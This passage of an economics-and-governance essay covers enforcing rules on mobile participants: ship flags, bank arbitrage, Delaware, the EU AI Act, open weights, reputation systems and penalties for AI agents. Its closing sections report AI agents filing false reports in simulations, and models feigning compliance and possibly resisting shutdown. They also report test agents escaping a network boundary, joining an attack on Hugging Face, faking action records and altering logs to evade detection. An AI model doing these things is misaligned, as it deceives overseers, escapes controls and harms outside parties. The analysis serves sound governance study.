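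Detention can force a shipowner to make repairs as well as impose a penalty. *The Inspection Iceberg*, by the ship-safety assessment company RightShip, reports that detained ships lost an average of 5.6 days in 2025. At the 2010 cost of running a foreign-flag ship, that is only about $42,000, plus lost freight. An owner might gladly pay that much to keep putting off a $500,000 repair, but the port can also insist on the repair, which removes the gain from further delay.

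In 2025, inspectors carried out 16,474 inspections and detained ships in 688 of them, or 4.18%, according to the Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026). They also banned 19 ships from the region's ports. The table shows how widely detention rates vary between flags.

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% |
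| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% |

The three largest open registers do much better than the worst flags, though not as well as Norway. FreightWaves' *Liberian flag challenges ‘flags of convenience’* reports the Liberian registry's argument that "flag of convenience" is no longer a fair shorthand for poor quality. The registry has an interest in saying so, but the detention figures partly support the claim. Those figures don't directly measure each fleet's safety, because inspectors concentrate on riskier ships and owners may send their better ships to Europe.

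The Paris MoU uses three years of these figures to place flags on a white, grey or black list, and the lists help decide which ships its inspectors visit. Ships under a bad flag therefore lose time in port, which gives good owners a reason to avoid that flag and gives registers a reason to compete on more than low cost. The Maritime Executive's *Panama Ship Registry Returns to Paris MoU "White List"* reports that Panama purged its register after criticism of substandard ships, and regained its place on the white list in July 2026.

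It is harder to tell how much safer they have made ships. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008), in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, studied Swedish records from 1996 to 2001 and found that reported deficiencies fell by 63% from one inspection to the next. Some of that fall may have happened anyway, since a ship that does unusually badly once will often do better the next time.

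The longer trend is less encouraging. According to figures from the trade magazine SWZ Maritime, deficiencies fell from about 3.3 per inspection in 2008 to 2.3 in 2017, after the Paris MoU began targeting risky ships more carefully. In 2025, inspectors found 3.1 per inspection. The detention rate has also risen since 2020, when it was 2.94%, and the Paris MoU has found no single area of non-compliance that explains the rise.

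Some shipowners respond to inspections by changing a ship's flag or the private society that certifies it. *Do Port State Control inspections influence flag- and class-hopping phenomena in shipping?* followed 7,500 vessels over six years and found that ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to make these changes, especially if they had done so before.

Other ships avoid the ports. The Paris MoU warns that substandard ships can escape its inspections by passing through its members' coastal waters without calling at a port. Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026) adds that more ships are sailing under fraudulent registrations. A tanker that sells its cargo in Asia gives up little by avoiding European ports, so even a permanent ban from them hardly deters its owner.

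### Banks that lend where rules are looser

Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, tested whether banks send money to countries with weaker banking rules. They measured the yearly growth in the loans and other assets that banks from 26 countries held in 120 countries between 1996 and 2007. They used surveys of bank regulators to measure how strict each country's rules were.

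They then estimated how the growth depended on the rules in both countries, allowing for income, distance, a common language, the strength of legal protections and any fixed differences between countries. Growth averaged 2.9% a year. The table shows the estimated change in growth, in percentage points, when one country's rules become stricter by one standard deviation.

| Rules that become stricter | In the banks' home country | In the receiving country |
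|---|---|---|
| Capital requirements | +1.05 | −0.77 |
| Disclosure of accounts | +1.60 | −0.93 |
| Supervisors' powers | +1.29 | −1.15 |

Lending abroad grew faster when rules were stricter at home and slower when they were stricter in the destination country. The disclosure results were weaker in some versions of the analysis. In a separate test of 301 large banks, those from strict countries were also more likely to open branches or subsidiaries in lax countries.

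Weak rules alone attracted little money, because banks want courts that make borrowers repay as well as light supervision. Weak rules had a much stronger effect in receiving countries with advanced economies, secure property rights and good protection for lenders. In a simpler estimate, a one-standard-deviation increase in protection for lenders was associated with about 6 percentage points more growth in a country's inflows, while moving from the strictest to the loosest limits on banks' activities was associated with only 2.6 points more.

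This is good evidence of a pattern but weaker evidence of its cause, because governments may change their rules in response to capital flows. Houston and his colleagues tried to rule this out by using features such as latitude and ethnic diversity to predict regulation, but these features probably affect bank lending in other ways too. The data also end before the 2008 crisis and the reforms that followed.

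Moving into a laxer country isn't always harmful. Karolyi and Taboada (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, examined 916 cross-border takeovers and found that buyers tended to come from countries with stronger rules than their targets. Karolyi concludes that some forms of regulatory arbitrage may not be a concern. For instance, a well-run bank that buys a badly run one may improve it.

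### Do governments race to the bottom?

If participants can leave, rule-makers may relax their rules to keep them, which can lead to a race to the bottom. Suppose two market operators both have strict rules. If one relaxes its rules alone, it takes $3 million of fees from the other but loses $1 million because buyers trust it less, for a net gain of $2 million. If the other has already relaxed, an operator loses $3 million by staying strict but only $1 million by relaxing too. Both operators therefore relax, and each ends up $1 million worse off than if both had stayed strict.

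This idea has been debated most in American company law. A company can incorporate in any state, wherever its offices are, and about two thirds of the largest choose Delaware. In 1974 the law professor William Cary accused Delaware of attracting them with rules that favoured managers over shareholders. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company with bad rules, so managers who needed capital would look for good rules.

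The evidence hasn't settled the dispute. Robert Daines found in 2001 that Delaware companies were worth more than similar companies elsewhere, as Winter would expect. Guhan Subramanian later found that only smaller firms had this advantage and that it had disappeared by the late 1990s.

Recent events look more like Cary's account. After a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla in January 2024, Tesla's shareholders voted to move the company's incorporation to Texas (Delaware's supreme court later restored the package). In March 2025, as other companies threatened to leave, Delaware made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with a controlling owner. The change shows that a credible threat to leave can strengthen ordinary lobbying. It doesn't prove that shareholders are worse off, since supporters said it made the law more predictable.

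Strict rules can also spread. The law professor Anu Bradford calls the spread of European Union rules the Brussels effect. The EU has a large, rich market and the staff to enforce demanding rules. It often regulates products sold to consumers, and a company can't avoid those rules by relocating because consumers, unlike capital, won't move with it. If making separate versions for different countries costs more than complying everywhere, the company applies the EU's rule worldwide.

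Apple's response to two European laws shows why the last condition matters. Apple changed the iPhone's charging socket worldwide after the EU required a common one for phones. But when the EU required it to allow rival app stores, Apple at first did so only there, because software is easy to vary by country.

So neither race is inevitable. Participants can easily escape rules on ship registration, incorporation and lending because they choose where to register, incorporate or lend. They have a harder time escaping rules on what people may sell to European consumers or which ships may enter European ports, because they want access to those consumers and ports and can't move them.

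### Keeping participants within reach

A rule-maker can use the same principle by basing its jurisdiction on where an action's effects fall. The market's operator could apply its delivery rules to every sale to one of its buyers, whatever the seller calls the transaction and wherever the seller is. This closes most loopholes based on legal form. But the operator still has to collect the penalty, which is difficult if the seller keeps all its money elsewhere.

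An enforcer can threaten to exclude participants even when it can't seize their assets. At 5% interest, a permanent ban would cost an owner about $2 million if access is worth $100,000 a year more than the next best market. But the threat has almost no effect on owners who could earn as much elsewhere, and they are the most likely to leave anyway.

Common minimum standards reduce the benefit of leaving. The global minimum tax sets a floor of 15% for companies with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If a company books $100 million of profit in a country that taxes it at 5%, the parent company's home country can collect roughly another $10 million, so the move saves little. This works without the low-tax country's consent, which makes it much stronger than a promise by every country not to undercut the others.

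The global minimum tax still has a large gap. In January 2026, after the United States had threatened retaliatory taxes, the participating countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main rules that let other countries collect the difference when profits are taxed below the minimum. Countries can still top up the tax on profits booked within their own borders. A common standard binds the strongest participant only if the others are willing to accept the consequences of insisting on it.

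A rule-maker who controls a scarce input can reach people who never enter its territory. In December 2022, Western governments barred their insurers and shipping firms from handling Russian oil sold above a price cap. Western insurers covered most of the world's large ships, so the restriction was powerful, but sellers of Russian oil assembled a "shadow fleet" of mostly old tankers with other insurance. *The Top Registries and Ship Owning Nations of the World*, a summary of UNCTAD's work, links the growth of this fleet and of flag-hopping to sanctions and tighter regulation. This kind of control works best when substitutes take a long time to build, but using it encourages people to build them.

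Advanced AI chips are harder to replace than insurance, and the United States has restricted their export to China since 2022. Smugglers have evaded some of these controls. A government that controls exports may also prefer to allow them. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia export its powerful H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue.

### AI providers outside the European Union

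The EU's AI Act applies based on where people use AI. It covers foreign companies that put an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, and foreign providers whose systems produce output for use in the EU. A company therefore can't avoid the law just by moving its servers to another country. Duties for providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

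Whether a provider complies depends largely on the staying condition. If European customers bring in $500 million of profit a year and compliance costs $50 million, the provider should stay. If they bring in only $5 million, it should leave, unless it can comply more cheaply. The largest American companies are probably in the first case, which gives the EU considerable power over them.

A company can also withhold part of what it offers. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, published in April 2025, didn't let people or companies based in the EU use the models' multimodal versions directly, though Europeans could still use other companies' products built on them. Such a restriction protects the EU from a non-compliant model only if people obey the licence.

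A provider with no European assets may stay in the market without complying. The AI Act requires many foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU, which gives regulators someone to contact but not necessarily any assets to collect fines from. Italy's data protection authority faced this problem under an older privacy law in January 2025, when it questioned the Chinese company DeepSeek about its chatbot. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from the Italian app stores of Apple and Google, which both had business in Italy to protect.

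### Models that nobody can withdraw

The R1 model remained available after the app was removed, because DeepSeek had published its weights earlier that month. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model. Anyone with suitable hardware could download a copy and use it without contacting DeepSeek again.

Publishing a model's weights limits what an enforcer can achieve. When a company keeps its weights private and serves customers over the internet, a regulator can order it to fix the model, restrict it or switch it off. After the company publishes the weights, it can correct the official version and ask websites to delete the old one, but it can't recall the copies on other people's computers. Users can also retrain their copies to remove safety features. The company may therefore be unable to carry out the regulator's order even if it has every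 reason to obey.

The AI Act exempts many open models from some of its duties, but not models that it classes as posing systemic risk. The threat of a fine can still deter a company from releasing a dangerous model, but a fine can't undo the release, so any safety test that might lead to a ban has to happen before release. An EU test also won't stop a developer outside the EU with no European business from publishing a model's weights.

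After release, enforcers have to look for other people they can reach. A European company that builds a product on the model has customers and assets to lose, and a data centre that runs it can cut off a user. Large models need a lot of expensive hardware, which makes their biggest users easier to find. Someone running a small model on a home computer needs neither the developer nor a data centre, and an enforcer usually learns of them only after they have done harm.

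## Using reputation and group punishment where there is no enforcer

When people beyond an enforcer's reach depend on one another, they can punish cheating themselves. The victim can refuse to deal with the cheat again, and so can everyone who hears about it. Economists call this community enforcement.

### How future trade replaces a fine

Suppose two owners trade in every round, and honest trade earns each of them v per round. Either can gain an extra g by cheating once, but the victim will then never trade with the cheat again, so the cheat loses v in every later round.

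To compare these amounts, economists use a discount factor, δ, which is the value today of a dollar in the next round. It is below 1 because money earns interest and because the relationship may end before the next round. A dollar in every later round is worth δ + δ² + δ³ + … today, which adds up to δ / (1 − δ). Honesty pays at least as well as cheating if

v × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ g.

If each later round of trade is worth $1,000 and cheating gains $10,000, then δ / (1 − δ) must be at least 10, so δ must be at least 10/11, or about 0.91. If the victim notices cheating only half the time, the expected loss halves, so δ must be at least 20/21, or about 0.95. This is the same deterrence condition as for a fine, except that the penalty is lost trade.

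Two owners who trade once a year at 5% interest, and are sure to continue, have a discount factor of about 0.95. If they trade every week, interest hardly matters, and the main risk is that the relationship will end. If there is a 10% chance after each round that they will never meet again, the discount factor is at most 0.9. Future trade is then worth at most $9,000, so an owner gains more by cheating.

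Cooperation is even harder to sustain when both owners know which trade will be the last. Neither has anything to lose by cheating in that trade, so both cheat. Honesty in the trade before it then earns no reward, so both cheat there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier trade. Even very patient owners may fail to cooperate, because if each expects the other to cheat, both will.

### Promises that no court could enforce

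A relational contract is an agreement that people keep because they value their future dealings, whether or not a court would enforce it. It is useful when both sides can see how well someone did a job but couldn't prove it to a judge. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, describe a valuable relationship as a bond, because a trader who cheats forfeits it.

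Suppose a buyer promises a seller a bonus for packing fragile goods carefully. Once the goods arrive safely, she could save money by not paying. If the arrangement is worth $400 a round more to her than buying elsewhere, and her discount factor is 0.9, breaking her word would cost her $3,600, so the seller can believe a promise of $3,000 but not one of $5,000.

In 1994, the economists George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy showed that better formal contracts can undermine such promises. If the buyer could replace the arrangement with an ordinary contract that was only $100 a round worse, breaking her word would cost her just $900, so the seller could no longer believe her promise of $3,000.

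### Punishing a cheat among strangers

If a trader cheats someone he will never meet again, his next partner can still punish him. Milgrom and colleagues show that this can be enough to keep traders honest if everybody knows who has cheated. Each trader cheats a partner who misbehaved in the previous round, and otherwise trades honestly. A trader who fails to punish someone he should is cheated in the next round, so he has a reason to punish even when it costs him money.

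In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), Michihiro Kandori showed that traders can sometimes cooperate even if they know nothing about one another and see only what their own partners do. Everyone starts out honest, but anyone who meets a cheat then cheats every later partner. Those partners do the same, and the cheating spreads until it reaches the person who started it.

Cheating spreads quickly because the number of cheats roughly doubles each round at first. If 1,000 traders meet at random, one cheat turns about 64% of them into cheats after ten rounds and 98% after twelve. With a million traders, the spread would take only about ten rounds longer. A patient trader therefore has good reason not to be the first to cheat.

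But a single mistake can also start the infection. Later work made the punishment temporary, which helps if mistakes are very rare. Wolitzky (2022) argues in *Cooperation in Large Societies* that the bigger danger in a large group is a few people who cheat whatever happens. Suppose each of 10,000 traders has a 1% chance of being such a person. There will be about 100 of them, but there could easily be ten more or ten fewer. The community therefore can't respond much to one extra cheat, so an ordinary trader gains by cheating.

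*Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) proves that cooperation under these conditions is impossible in large anonymous groups. Showing traders their partners' names helps little unless the same pairs meet often. Splitting traders into smaller groups can help, but they then miss profitable deals with outsiders. Gossip is more promising, because a trader who hears his partner's opinion of everyone else learns far more than he would from one deal.

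### A judge who only keeps records

Gossip becomes expensive when traders live far apart. Milgrom and colleagues model a cheaper solution, inspired by the medieval fairs of Champagne in France, where merchants from distant towns met to trade. They imagine a private judge who can't seize anyone's property. Each round of trade has five steps:

1. Each trader pays the judge to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment against him.
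2. They trade, and either of them may cheat.
3. A victim who paid for the check in step 1 may complain, at his own expense.
4. If the complaint is true, the judge orders the cheat to pay compensation, but can't force him to.
5. If he doesn't pay, the judge records that, and later partners refuse to trade honestly with him.

For this to work, a cheat must prefer paying the judgment to losing his future trade, and paying must cost him at least what he gained. Let Q be the price of a check and F the full cost to the cheat of paying. The two requirements are

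(v − Q) × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ F ≥ g.

The victim must also receive enough to cover the cost of complaining, or the judge will never hear about the cheating.

A numerical example shows how much friction the system can tolerate. Honest trade earns $1,000 and cheating earns $7,000. A check costs a third of the honest profit, complaining costs $3,000, and half of any payment is lost before it reaches the victim. With a discount factor of 0.9, future trade is worth $6,000 after paying for checks. A cheat is therefore just willing to pay $6,000, which is all he gained by cheating, and the victim receives $3,000, which covers the cost of complaining.

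Traders pay the judge to check a partner's record for unpaid judgments because only those who pay can complain, and partners would cheat anyone who couldn't. The fees also give the judge a reason to stay honest. If he threatens to report a false judgment unless a trader pays him, a trader who expects one payment to lead to more demands will refuse and stay away, and the judge will lose his fee. Milgrom and colleagues think it is harder to stop a judge from taking a bribe to hide a real unpaid judgment, since both he and the cheat gain.

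The model shows that a record-keeper without force could support trade, but the Champagne fairs are poor evidence that one did. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, find that public institutions, not private judges, enforced contracts at the fairs. Even Milgrom and colleagues say the fairs controlled who could enter and jailed merchants caught cheating.

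### Why cheap new names destroy the threat

A record of unpaid judgments is useless if a cheat can come back under another name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analyse this problem for online communities, where a new identity may take only a few keystrokes. Punishment can never leave a cheat who changes names worse off than a newcomer, so if other people trust newcomers, he can take the profit, drop the name and receive the same trust again.

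The community can respond by treating newcomers badly. In Friedman and Resnick's model, newcomers must cooperate with established members, who sometimes cheat them in return. These "dues" give people a reason to keep an old name, but honest newcomers are cheated too. If people stay for ten rounds on average, the community loses about 5% of the possible gains from cooperation because of the dues. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement can do much better in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes.

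An entry fee has a similar effect, but it must be large enough to deter the richest cheats and may then keep out honest people who are poor. In the market, a new name has to cost at least $10,000 to remove the gain from a false report if traders notice every one, and at least $20,000 if they notice only half.

Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person one identifier that can't be replaced. An intermediary checks who is applying, then uses a form of encryption to certify a pseudonym without seeing it. Other members can follow the pseudonym's record without learning the person's real name. In the market, the identifier would have to belong to the agent's owner, who could otherwise start a new agent after every fraud.

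A trader with a permanent name may still show only the good parts of their record. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2024) studies people who choose which evidence about their past to disclose, and finds that a longer expected career doesn't always support more cooperation. An operator should therefore publish each trader's whole record itself.

### The Maghribi traders

The Maghribi traders, studied by the historian Avner Greif, are probably the best-known historical case of group punishment. These Jewish merchants traded around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century and relied on agents in distant ports to sell their goods. An agent could easily steal some of the money and blame low prices. Greif argued that the merchants hired agents only from their own coalition, and that all of them refused to hire an agent who had cheated any member.

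He also explained why a merchant would join a boycott of an agent who had cheated somebody else. An agent whom the other merchants already refuse to hire has much less future work to lose by cheating than an honest agent does, so a merchant would have to pay him more to keep him honest.

Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, call Greif's account of the Maghribi traders untenable. They say that none of his examples shows that a coalition existed, and that the traders used the legal system to enforce agreements with their agents. They accept that some traders formed a network of trusted associates who helped enforce contracts informally. Greif replied in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008) that courts had only a marginal role in long-distance trade, and accused his critics of relying on legal actions unrelated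 to that trade.

The lack of recorded boycotts among the Maghribi traders doesn't show that the threat of a boycott failed, because merchants would seldom need to carry out a threat that worked. But agents may have stayed honest partly because merchants could also sue them. The Maghribi traders are therefore decent evidence that reputation helped long-distance trade, but weak evidence that it could have replaced the courts.

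### The diamond dealers of New York

In 1992, the law professor Lisa Bernstein described a modern example, New York's Diamond Dealers Club. Its members often sealed valuable deals with a handshake and took disputes to the club's own arbitrators. The club could fine, suspend or expel a member. If someone didn't pay an arbitration award, the club publicised his name, and diamond exchanges in other countries spread the news. Many dealers were Orthodox Jews who lived and worshipped together, so a cheat could lose his standing among his neighbours as well as his business.

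The dealers could ask a court to enforce an arbitrator's award, but they rarely needed to while a good reputation was worth more than a stolen diamond.

Another law professor, Barak Richman, reported in 2017 that trust among the dealers had deteriorated badly. The trade had become more global, and new competitors and online selling had reduced the profits of traditional dealers. In the repeated-game condition, v had fallen while g had not, so the club's rules could deter fewer people even if they stayed the same.

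### Experiments on groups that punish their own members

Historical cases rarely show what would have happened without the punishments. Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner tested this in a laboratory for their 1992 paper *Covenants with and without a Sword*. Groups of eight people repeatedly chose how much to take from a shared resource, which became less productive as the group used it more. Without discussion or fines, groups in the main version earned only about a fifth of what the resource could have yielded.

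In some groups, members could pay a fee to fine one another but couldn't talk. They earned somewhat more from the resource, but after subtracting the fees and fines, they ended up with less than groups without fines. Some members who were fined took revenge. When groups could hold one discussion and choose their own system of fines, those that adopted one earned about 90% of the maximum after subtracting fines and fees.

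These results are good evidence that a small group can govern itself without an outside authority choosing its rules or deciding whom to punish. They also suggest that people need to agree on what deserves punishment before they start punishing. But only a few groups adopted their own fines, and those groups may already have been more cooperative. The experimenters also handled two of the hardest parts of enforcement by telling members how much others had taken and making sure that offenders paid.

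Outside the laboratory, people may be unwilling to put pressure on those they don't know well. Wolitzky describes research by Edward Miguel and Mary Kay Gugerty in rural western Kenya, where school committees in ethnically diverse areas put less pressure on parents who owed fees, and schools received less funding. Miguel and Gugerty think social sanctions are possible within an ethnic group because its members have dense ties, but not between groups.

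### AI agents that report one another

Online markets replace village gossip with ratings, which give people a new way to cheat. Wolitzky cites evidence that eBay sellers retaliated against buyers who rated them badly, which gave buyers a reason not to leave bad ratings. In 2008, eBay stopped letting sellers rate buyers.

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested whether AI agents would misuse such a system. It simulated agents that marketed products on social media, chatbots that competed for users, and fishing fleets that shared a lake. In each simulation, half the agents were "good" and half "bad". Some bad agents were trained on unrelated examples of harmful behaviour, such as incorrect medical advice, while others were told to win at all costs or to misuse the reporting system.

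The simulations ran for 15 rounds. Agents received written rules and could report others for breaking them, and a removed agent earned nothing more. Bad agents broke the rules more often and filed false reports against competitors. Some did this without being trained or told to.

In the simplest system, every report led to removal. When harmful training had produced the bad agents, this system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones in the marketing and chatbot simulations. It did better in the fishing simulation, where overfishing by others also hurt the bad agents, and most of the bad agents' reports were accurate.

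Ye and Steinhardt compared this system with four others in three environments, with four kinds of bad agent. They scored each system on how well it removed rule-breakers while sparing other agents, with random removal scoring 1.

| System | Treatment of reports | Lowest score in 12 settings | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Removes every reported agent | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Checked | Has a small AI model check each report first | 0.92 | 5.07 |
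| Backfire | Also removes anyone whose report fails the check | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | Gives more weight to reporters with good records | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | Also lowers reputation more for each further false report | 1.77 | 4.47 |

RepVote calculates an agent's reputation from its number of accurate reports, a, and false ones, b:

reputation = (2 + a) / (3 + a + b).

A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. The system adds up the reputations of everyone who reports the same agent and runs a check once the total reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check, but an agent with a poor record needs others to report the same agent.

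An agent with four accurate and four false reports still has a reputation of 0.55. EscRepVote replaces b with k × (1 + 2 + … + b), where k sets how severe the penalty is. With k = 3, the same record gives a reputation of only 0.16, which keeps falling if the agent continues to mix accurate and false reports.

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, and in eight it needed less checking than the Checked system. Backfire did best in several settings where bad agents had instructions to misuse reports, but it also removed good agents for honest mistakes. An operator that doesn't know what kind of cheats it will face should therefore prefer EscRepVote.

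The results come from simulations that simply divide agents into good and bad, and a clever cheat might learn to fool the model that checks reports. The agents also depended on the platform to remove others, since they couldn't do it themselves. Reputation gave this central enforcer better information and, in most settings, made it cheaper to run, much as the medieval judge's records made a boycott possible.

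### Where group punishment breaks down

Community enforcement is better suited to small temptations than to large ones. *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* compares it with fixed partnerships when people sometimes misread what others have done. The benefits of community enforcement fall faster than those of fixed partnerships as mistakes become more common or cheating becomes more profitable. A community of strangers may therefore be able to enforce punctual delivery but not the safe return of a $1 million deposit.

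A group that can't identify the offender may punish everyone, which hurts innocent people and deters very little. Suppose 10,000 sellers each have a 1% chance of filing a false report by mistake, and the market closes for a month if there are 100 or more false reports. It will close about half the time even if nobody cheats, yet one deliberate false report has only about a 4% chance of causing the closure. Raising the limit to 130 makes accidental closures rare, but it also cuts that 4% chance to below one in a thousand. Wolitzky shows that collective penalties quickly become almost useless as the group grows.

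A boycott, like a ban by the operator, hardly hurts an owner who could earn nearly as much outside the group. If the other members depend on the owner's trade, a boycott could hurt them more than it hurts the owner. An owner powerful enough to win a contest over the rules might also punish them for attempting a boycott.

### When a specialised enforcer does better

A group that faces these problems can appoint someone to do the punishing. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, compare this with community enforcement in a model where enforcers also need a reason to do their job. An enforcer benefits when other people cooperate, and they stop cooperating if he fails to punish an offender. He therefore punishes offenders to protect his future benefits, even though punishing leaves him worse off in the short run.

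Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that if everyone else stops cooperating when an enforcer punishes an offender, the total penalty on the offender can shrink, because the enforcer has less future cooperation to protect and so spends less on punishment. Suppose future cooperation is worth $10,000 to the enforcer, and every dollar he spends on punishment costs the offender $3. He is willing to spend $10,000, which costs the offender $30,000. If everyone else also stops cooperating for a while, and this costs the enforcer and the offender $2,000 each, the enforcer will spend only $8,000. The offender then loses $24,000 from the punishment and $2,000 from the lost cooperation, or $26,000 in total.

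If each dollar of punishment costs the offender only 50 cents, combining the enforcer with community punishment now imposes the larger loss, $6,000 compared with $5,000 from the enforcer alone. In the model, groups with effective enforcers should rely on them and return to normal cooperation after a single punishment, while groups with weak enforcers should add some community punishment. If members can withhold the benefits of cooperation from the offender alone, ostracism is the best form of community punishment to add.

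Specialised enforcers are also more attractive in larger and more patient groups. This fits Greif's contrast between the Maghribi traders and their Genoese rivals, who relied more on public institutions. He argued that those institutions were more efficient as trade expanded in the late Middle Ages.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model also suggests who can guard the guards, as Juvenal asked. Senior enforcers can discipline junior ones, and the community can discipline those at the top by withdrawing its cooperation. But the model doesn't directly cover an enforcer who uses force to rob the people he is meant to protect. The threat of losing the community's cooperation restrains such an enforcer only while he needs it.

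## Enforcing rules against AI agents

The seller's agent in the market owns nothing, has no career and can't go to prison. The operator punishes a false report by taking a deposit that belongs to the agent's owner. The loss may persuade the owner to choose a better agent or supervise this one more closely, but it affects the agent's behavior only if something connects the loss to the agent's decisions.

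### What a penalty does to software

A penalty can deter a breach, and it can also stop an offender from repeating one. Prison does both to a person who fears it. A penalty on software often has only one of these effects. The threat of deletion doesn't deter a program that has no interest in its own future, but deleting the program does stop it from filing more false reports.

| Penalty | Whom it can deter | Must the agent care about its future? | Effect without any deterrence |
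|---|---|---|---|
| Fine on the owner | The owner | No | Pays for some of the harm |
| Loss of a deposit | The owner, up to the amount deposited | No | Pays for some of the harm, and faster |
| Withdrawal of permissions | The owner, if access is valuable | Only if the threat is meant for the agent | Stops breaches that need those permissions |
| Retraining | The developer, who bears the cost | Only if the threat is meant for the agent | Changes how every updated copy behaves |
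| Shutdown | The owner, who loses the agent's work | Only if the threat is meant for the agent | Stops that copy |

An agent can respond to a fine without having any money of its own. If its owner tells it to maximise profit after penalties, it should treat a 5% chance of losing $100,000 for a false report as a $5,000 expense. This works as long as the agent pursues its task and estimates the risk correctly.

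Threatening the agent is riskier. An agent with a long task may avoid an action that would make it lose permissions it needs later, or, for the same reason, it may take the action and hide it. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, note that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it keeps them. They also cite tests in which models appeared to comply while pursuing other aims. Developers are therefore probably safer using retraining to fix an agent than to threaten one.

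Agents can also be copied, so if the operator shuts one down, the owner can start an identical one a minute later. Retraining changes every copy that receives the update, but usually only the developer can do it, and somebody has to check that it worked.

### Removing a move instead of pricing it

An operator can also take the forbidden move away. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, use a standard division of a mechanism into two parts. A decision rule, x, restricts what can happen, and a transfer rule, m, assigns payments and penalties. Participant i's payoff is

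v_i = u_i(x, θ_i) + m_i,

where θ_i is what participant i privately knows. A fine changes m. Software that refuses to release a payment until a courier confirms delivery changes x, and it works just as well on an agent that ignores fines or makes honest mistakes.

Limiting payments can also make an existing penalty large enough to deter false reports. The expected penalty in the market is $5,000, so if the operator caps each owner's unverified payments at slightly less than that, a false report is no longer profitable. But honest sellers also have to wait for their money.

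Limits on agents can also fail. In 2026, OpenAI agents under test got past the boundary meant to keep them off the open internet. According to a letter to the company from the office of US Representative Casar, they first did so on 26 May. OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, but the tests continued both times. About 700 agents later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

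The alarms worked in this case, but nobody stopped the tests. An operator that relies on a technical limit therefore also needs a person or program with the authority and a reason to halt the agent as soon as an alarm goes off.

### Kolt's case against the familiar tools

In *Governing AI Agents*, the law professor Noam Kolt (2026) considers incentives, monitoring and enforcement in turn, and argues that methods designed for human agents may not transfer to artificial ones.

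Pay and penalties work by appealing to self-interest, which an AI agent may not have. A developer might be able to build it in, but an agent that cares about its own money would have a conflict of interest with its owner. The law of agency exists largely to control such conflicts, so it would be perverse to create one on purpose. Kolt adds that AI agents often do harm because they are incompetent at an unfamiliar task, which better incentives don't fix.

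Monitoring takes a lot of work when agents act faster than people and do things people find hard to judge. If a person has to check everything, the owner loses much of the benefit of using an agent. Other AI agents could do the checking, but they may have the same faults, and people might trust the arrangement too much. Finding a breach also doesn't by itself punish or prevent anything.

Enforcement normally means dismissal, legal penalties or reputational damage. Kolt points out that shutting down an agent may cause serious losses if important work depends on it, and that some agents might resist. Giving agents a desire for freedom so that they fear losing it would make them more likely to resist.

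These are good reasons to doubt that punishing an agent will work, but weaker reasons to doubt that penalizing people will, because an owner who pays for an incompetent agent's mistakes has a reason to replace it, whatever the agent wants. The contrast between motivation and competence also omits a third kind of failure, in which an agent does its assigned task well but by forbidden means.

Kolt bases his own proposals on three principles: inclusivity, visibility and liability. Inclusivity means that agents should consider people other than their users. Otherwise, an agent running an online shop might serve its owner perfectly while discriminating unfairly between customers. Kolt leaves open whose interests should count and how to weigh them, and he notes that the problem becomes harder when one company's agents negotiate for both the buyer and the seller. The other two principles are more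 immediately useful to an enforcer.

### What must exist before a penalty can land

An enforcer has to know whose agent committed the breach. Kolt supports identifiers that show when an AI agent is involved in an activity. In the market, each identifier should link to an owner the operator has verified, because the operator can't tell from the label "AI agent" alone whose deposit to take. The identifier should also cover any sub-agents the agent creates. Otherwise an owner could use a disposable sub-agent to file the false reports.

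The enforcer also needs records of what the agent did. Software can log its actions in far more detail than a human employee could, and Kolt recommends logging, real-time surveillance and giving outside auditors more access to the underlying models. But Rauba and colleagues observe that an agent that delegates work may not see the information its sub-agents used, so a log of the final answer won't necessarily show which agent went wrong.

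Agents can also tamper with evidence. The Office of Representative Casar reports that investigators of the Hugging Face attack found that agents had faked records of their actions and tried to alter logs to avoid detection. The market's operator should therefore keep its logs where no trading agent can change them, and compare them with outside evidence such as courier records.

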